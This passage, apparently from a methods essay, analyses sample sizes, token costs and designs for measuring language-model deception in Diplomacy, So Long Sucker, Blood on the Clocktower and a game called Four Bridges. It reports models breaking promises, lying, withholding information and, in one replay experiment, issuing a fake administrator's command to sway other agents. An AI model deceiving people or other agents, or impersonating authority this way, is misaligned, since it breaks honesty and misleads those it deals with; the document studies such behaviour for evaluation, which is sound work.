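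Those two scores are a single measurement, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%. If Cicero averages 25.8%, the other six players must average (100 − 25.8)/6 = 12.4%. The proper comparison is with 14.3%, the average for seven equal players. The main text gives no error bars. If Cicero's scores varied as much as those of SearchBot, the earlier no-press agent, the standard error over 40 games would be about 5.5 points and the 95% interval would run from 15% to 36% (own calculation). Forty games were therefore just about enough to show that Cicero was better than the average player in that league, but the size of its advantage remained very uncertain, and the 5,277 messages don't reduce that uncertainty.

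Li and colleagues' December 2025 study of negotiation tactics used far more games, 4,000, but people played all of them. The language models only wrote replies to messages from 1,000 negotiation phases sampled from human games, and they never issued an order. The study therefore provides plenty of data on how the models' writing differs from people's, but none on whether the models keep promises or win.

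With 4,000 games, the human half of that study could detect small effects. Li and colleagues compared players' use of eight tactics, such as apologizing or sharing information, with the supply centers they gained that year. All eight correlations were positive but small, from 0.13 to 0.24. Their regressions use standard errors that don't allow for players sharing a game, which usually makes results look too certain. That hardly matters here, because the weakest correlation would be about eight standard errors from zero even if each game counted as a single observation (own calculation). In a study of 20 games, that correlation would be too small to detect reliably, because the standard error would be more than 0.2.

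## Token cost per game and cheaper designs

Providers charge for language models by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Input (the prompt) and output (the reply, including any hidden reasoning) have separate prices. The cost of a Diplomacy game therefore depends on how many calls the harness makes and how long they are:

cost per game = seats × movement phases × calls per phase × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

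Suppose GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, plays all seven countries from 1901 to 1920, which is 40 movement phases. In each phase, every player makes five calls: three for messages, one for a private summary and one for orders. That makes 7 × 40 × 5 = 1,400 calls. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Assuming 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per call, each call costs $0.10 + $0.05 = $0.15, and the game costs $210.

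Caching can nearly halve the game's cost. When a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier work, and OpenAI discounts the reused tokens by 90%. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, the game costs about $110. That share is plausible if the harness puts the rules and the board at the start of each prompt. The board doesn't change during a phase, so four of a player's five calls can reuse the text from the first.

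Prices have fallen since then. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the successor, released on November 17, at $8 per million tokens for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input. The same game now costs $168, or $83 with caching. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra launch* (2026), storing new text in the cache costs $10 per million tokens instead of $8, which adds about $6 per game.

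The token counts are less certain than the prices. Prompts in *Four Bridges*, the deadly-room game described earlier, were 11,000 to 22,000 tokens long, even though its discussion and voting last only 70 seconds. GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning can't be switched off, so 1,000 output tokens per call may be too few. At 5,000 tokens per call, the cached game would cost about $307 instead of $83 (own calculation).

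A model with a higher price per token doesn't always cost more to run. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra cost about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, despite a price per token 2.5 times as high, because it used a third as many tokens. On a broader set of tests, it used only about 10% fewer tokens and cost 75% more per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results from fewer output tokens. A pilot of two or three games can measure how many tokens a model uses in Diplomacy.

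Accepting slower responses in exchange for a discount can make a game more expensive. TrustList reports that OpenAI offers a 30% discount on requests that it may take up to two hours to complete. A game has 40 × 5 = 200 steps that must happen in order, so it would last almost 17 days if each step took two hours. A study could run all its games at once, but two-hour waits would still outlast the standard 30-minute cache. Without caching, the discounted game costs $118, which is more than an ordinary cached game.

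### From one game to a study

Multiplying the November prices by some of the game counts from earlier gives these budgets (own calculation):

| Comparison | Games | Without caching | With 80% cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal rates of 40% and 50%, both models in every game | 42 | $7,100 | $3,500 |
| The same rates, models in separate games | 94 | $15,800 | $7,800 |
| Win rates of 1/7 and 2/7, both models in every game | 157 | $26,400 | $13,000 |
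| Betrayal rates of 18 models, all pairs | 301 | $50,600 | $25,000 |

The table assumes that every seat is priced like GPT-6.2 Astra and that no player is eliminated. Real games should cost somewhat less for the same token counts, because eliminated players stop making calls.

Published costs are of a similar size. Duffy and colleagues spent between $15 (Mistral-Small) and $250 (o3) to test one model in 20 games against six copies of a small, cheap model, or $0.75 to $12.50 per game. Nearly all of the $12.50 paid for o3's own seat, so a game with o3 in all seven seats would have cost roughly $83 (own calculation). Outside Diplomacy, *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) reports that four Gemini 4 agents used about $520 of tokens to finish Minecraft in just over a day of play.

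The closest recent comparison is a benchmark for Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a secret evil team tries to kill the good players before they find and execute its leader. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, spent about $20,000 of API credits on building the harness and running the games. The rankings come from 386 games, so each cost at most about $52 on average. In each game, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. A win can therefore be credited to one model, but each game still produces only one result, however many copies play.

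Those 386 games can support some of the ranking. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 4.6, a model released seven months earlier, by about 430 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 92% of their games. If we assume that ten models shared the games equally, each played about 77, and the margin of error around an even win rate is about ±11 percentage points, or ±80 Elo points (own calculation). The 430-point lead is far outside that margin, but a 50-point lead would fall within it.

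### Longer games or more games

A study with a fixed budget can play a few long games or many short ones. Let F be the cost of a game that doesn't depend on its length, c the cost of each additional observation, and m the number of observations per game. A budget B then pays for G = B/(F + cm) games. Putting this into the variance formula with the design effect gives:

variance = (σ²/B) × (F + cm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

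Multiplying this out leaves one term that shrinks as m grows, F(1 − ρ)/m, and one that grows, cρm. The variance is smallest when they are equal:

m = √[(F/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Long games make sense when starting a game is expensive or when the observations within a game are nearly independent. Starting a Diplomacy game costs almost nothing, because nearly all the money is spent on the phases. The main fixed overhead is probably the time someone spends checking each log for crashes and default holds.

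Suppose that check costs $20 per game. A cached phase costs $83/40 = $2.07, and if the tested model makes 2.5 promises per phase, as France did in the opening example, each promise costs $0.83. With ρ = 0.1, the best number is √(20/0.83 × 9), or about 15 promises, which is a game of only three years. The table shows what $5,000 would buy (own calculation):

| Length of game | Promises per game | Games | Effective sample size |
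|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 207 | 739 |
| 3 years | 15 | 154 | 963 |
| 10 years | 50 | 81 | 686 |
| 20 years | 100 | 48 | 440 |

Ten-year games therefore give about 56% more information than twenty-year games for the same money. The advantage of three-year games is smaller than it appears, because promises made close together are probably more alike. If ρ were 0.2 in the three-year games, their effective sample size would fall to about 608, below that of the ten-year games.

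The larger problem is that short games leave out late betrayals. Suppose model A breaks 30% of its promises in the first ten years and 60% in the next ten, while model B breaks 40% throughout. With equal numbers of promises in each decade, A looks more honest in ten-year games (30% against 40%) and less honest in twenty-year games (45% against 40%). The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that early and late promises are broken at the same rate. Kramár and colleagues' contract-making agent, described earlier, also committed most of its few breaches late.

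A reversal of this kind has already appeared in So Long Sucker, a simpler game in which four players need each other's help but must eventually betray an ally to win. The post *So Long Sucker* describes 162 games between language models with different numbers of chips. With three chips, games lasted about 17 turns, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of them while Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9%. With seven chips, games lasted about 54 turns, and GPT-OSS won 10% while Gemini won 90%. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* gives the same figures from 146 games, presumably an earlier count of the same experiment, and reports win rates of 35% for GPT-OSS and 50% for Gemini with five chips.

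Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 67% to 10%, which would be about 4.6 standard errors even with only 20 games at each length (own calculation). But the extra chips made the game more complex as well as longer, so the reversal doesn't show what stopping a Diplomacy game early would do.

Players may also behave differently if they know when the game will end. A model that knows the game stops in 1910 has little reason to keep its promises in the fall of that year, since nobody can retaliate. Hiding the limit avoids this problem, and the first ten years should then look like those of a longer game. Duffy and colleagues give cost as one reason for stopping their games at the end of 1925.

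### Cheap fixed opponents

A study of only one or two models can fill the other seats with cheaper ones. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of a complete game between 24-billion-parameter models at about $1. With caching, a game with one GPT-6.2 Astra against six of these small models would cost about $13. Comparing two models at Astra's price this way, in 94 separate games, would cost about $1,200 instead of $7,800 (own calculation).

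The saving disappears when there are seven expensive models to compare. In the 42-game schedule, every seat produces data on a model being studied, at $12 per seat per game. With cheap opponents, each model needs its own game at $13. The full schedule costs about $3,500, while running 42 games against cheap opponents for each of the seven models costs about $3,700.

Using weak opponents to save money limits the claim to how a model treats weak players. A model may break more promises to them because they can't punish it, or fewer because it can win without deceit. Before making a general claim, researchers should run some games against strong opponents and check whether the difference between the tested models reverses.

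### Starting both models from the same position

In a paired comparison, two models play the same country from the same starting position against the same opponents, and the analysis uses the difference between their results, as Miller recommends for test questions. If the two results have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. For betrayal rates of 40% and 50%, the number of games needed per model would fall from 47 to about 25 (own calculation).

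All standard Diplomacy games start from the same position, so pairing two of them from Spring 1901 matches little more than the country and the opponents. After a few turns of different messages, the games may have almost nothing else in common. Pairing helps more when games start from varied mid-game positions. France may have an undefended ally next door in one position and a strong enemy on each border in another. Both models would probably betray more in the first, and comparing them within each position removes that shared variation.

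Researchers can save such positions from earlier games using almost no extra tokens. However, the tested model then takes over a France whose earlier player made promises, chose allies and perhaps kept a diary, and it may break those promises more readily than its own. A study should therefore count only promises made after the model takes over.

### Replaying one phase

Duffy and colleagues replayed single phases, a method they call Critical State Analysis. They saved a position, changed one thing, such as a prompt, and ran that phase 30 to 120 times. They estimate that this takes about 1/80 of the tokens needed to play the same number of full games to 1930. An experiment with 120 replays cost less than $10, or about 8 cents per replay.

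One experiment tested persuasion from a position in Spring 1920 in which every other country considered Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey had to win the others over using one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake administrator's command that the others were supposed to obey. Three models took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials per method, and Mistral-Small played every other country. A trial succeeded if another country stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. Lies and apologies worked markedly better than reason or appeals to empathy and fairness.

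The paper's discussion reports success rates of 31% for the fake command and 11% for lies. It isn't clear what these percentages measure, because according to the chart's caption, the command succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method and differed mainly in how far it shifted the ratings. Every trial used the same position and the same listener, so more replays would give more precise rates for how Mistral-Small responds to a cornered Turkey, but wouldn't show how it responds to a strong France or how other models respond.

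In this design, the position is the cluster. Miller's example of repeated test questions shows how little extra replays can add. If the chance of a betrayal is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across positions, the variance between positions is 1/12 and the total variance is 1/4, so ρ is 1/3. The following table divides 240 replays in different ways (own calculation):

| Positions | Replays of each | Effective sample size | Standard error |
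|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 5.9 | 21 points |
| 8 | 30 | 22.5 | 11 points |
| 80 | 3 | 144 | 4 points |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 3 points |

A single position replayed 120 times provides about as much evidence on a model's general betrayal rate as three independent observations. The allocation formula above also applies here, with positions in place of games. If a cached $83 game supplies ten usable positions, each costs about $8. Replaying a phase with seven expensive models costs about $2, so the best number of replays per position is √(4 × 2), or about three. If old game logs supply the positions for free, one replay of each is best. Positions from the same game resemble each other too, so the analysis should cluster by the original game.

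120 replays are a good choice for a claim about a particular position. A developer testing whether a new prompt stops a model from issuing invalid orders in one crowded position doesn't need to account for variation between positions. Duffy and colleagues used replays this way to improve their prompts. With Devstral-Small in every seat, adding a short list of possible moves, adding examples of support orders and leaving out the order history each raised the share of successful orders.

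Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce the number of replays needed. Doing so changes the behavior under study. If a model betrays its ally in 40% of replays at its normal setting, always choosing the most likely action would turn that into 0%. In the evenly spread example, it also triples the variance between positions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

Choosing positions because something dramatic happened in them biases the result. Under the same even spread, the average betrayal rate is 50% across all positions but 67% across those where the model betrayed someone in the original game (own calculation). A selection rule that ignores the outcome avoids this bias. For example, a study could use every position in which an ally has left a supply center undefended next to one of the model's units.

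Even with well-chosen positions, replaying one phase can show only whether a model breaks its word that turn, not whether the victim retaliates, whether the alliance recovers or who wins. Continuing each replay for two or three game years would capture some of that but would use four to six times as many tokens.

### A shorter game with more runs

A different game can use far fewer tokens than any version of Diplomacy. Token use has also influenced the design of other benchmarks. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a test on the hidden-role game Werewolf that began with a simple six-player setup because even that was "already costly in tokens".

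*Four Bridges* uses a short game in which four agents have 35 seconds to talk and 35 seconds to choose a room. Each of the eight models played the informed agent in 49 runs, for 392 runs in total, and met each of the other seven models as an opponent 21 times, so opponents were equally balanced across the informed models. Each run produces one classification, so there is no design effect within a run. If each agent makes about eight calls with 15,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a run costs about $5 at GPT-6.2 Astra's uncached price. The whole set would cost about $2,000, the same as 12 uncached Diplomacy games (own calculation).

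Even so, 49 runs per model are enough to detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more when rates are near 50%. GPT-5.6 Luna behaved deceptively in 49% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 59%, which isn't a significant difference. GLM-5.2 did so in 78%. Its difference from Luna has a p-value of 0.006, but isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 28 pairs of models. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference would take almost 400 runs per model. At $5 per run, that is about $2,000 per model, which a modest research budget could cover.

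Because each run uses few tokens, researchers can also test whether a result depends on the setup. In a second set of 392 runs, *Four Bridges* added a sentence to the prompt telling all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying which one. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deceptive behavior fell from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 remained highly deceptive. The added sentence changed the models' ranking, an effect that more runs of the original version would not have revealed.

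A single two-minute encounter can't replace Diplomacy for claims about loyalty, though, because the agents have no old alliances to betray and no later turns in which to retaliate. The measure also counts silence as deception. Grok 4.6 reached 100% mostly by withholding what it knew or endorsing a plan that sent someone else into the deadly room, and neither would count as a broken promise in Diplomacy. Long games are still needed to test whether a model that is highly deceptive in this game could keep its word to an ally through twenty years of a Diplomacy game.
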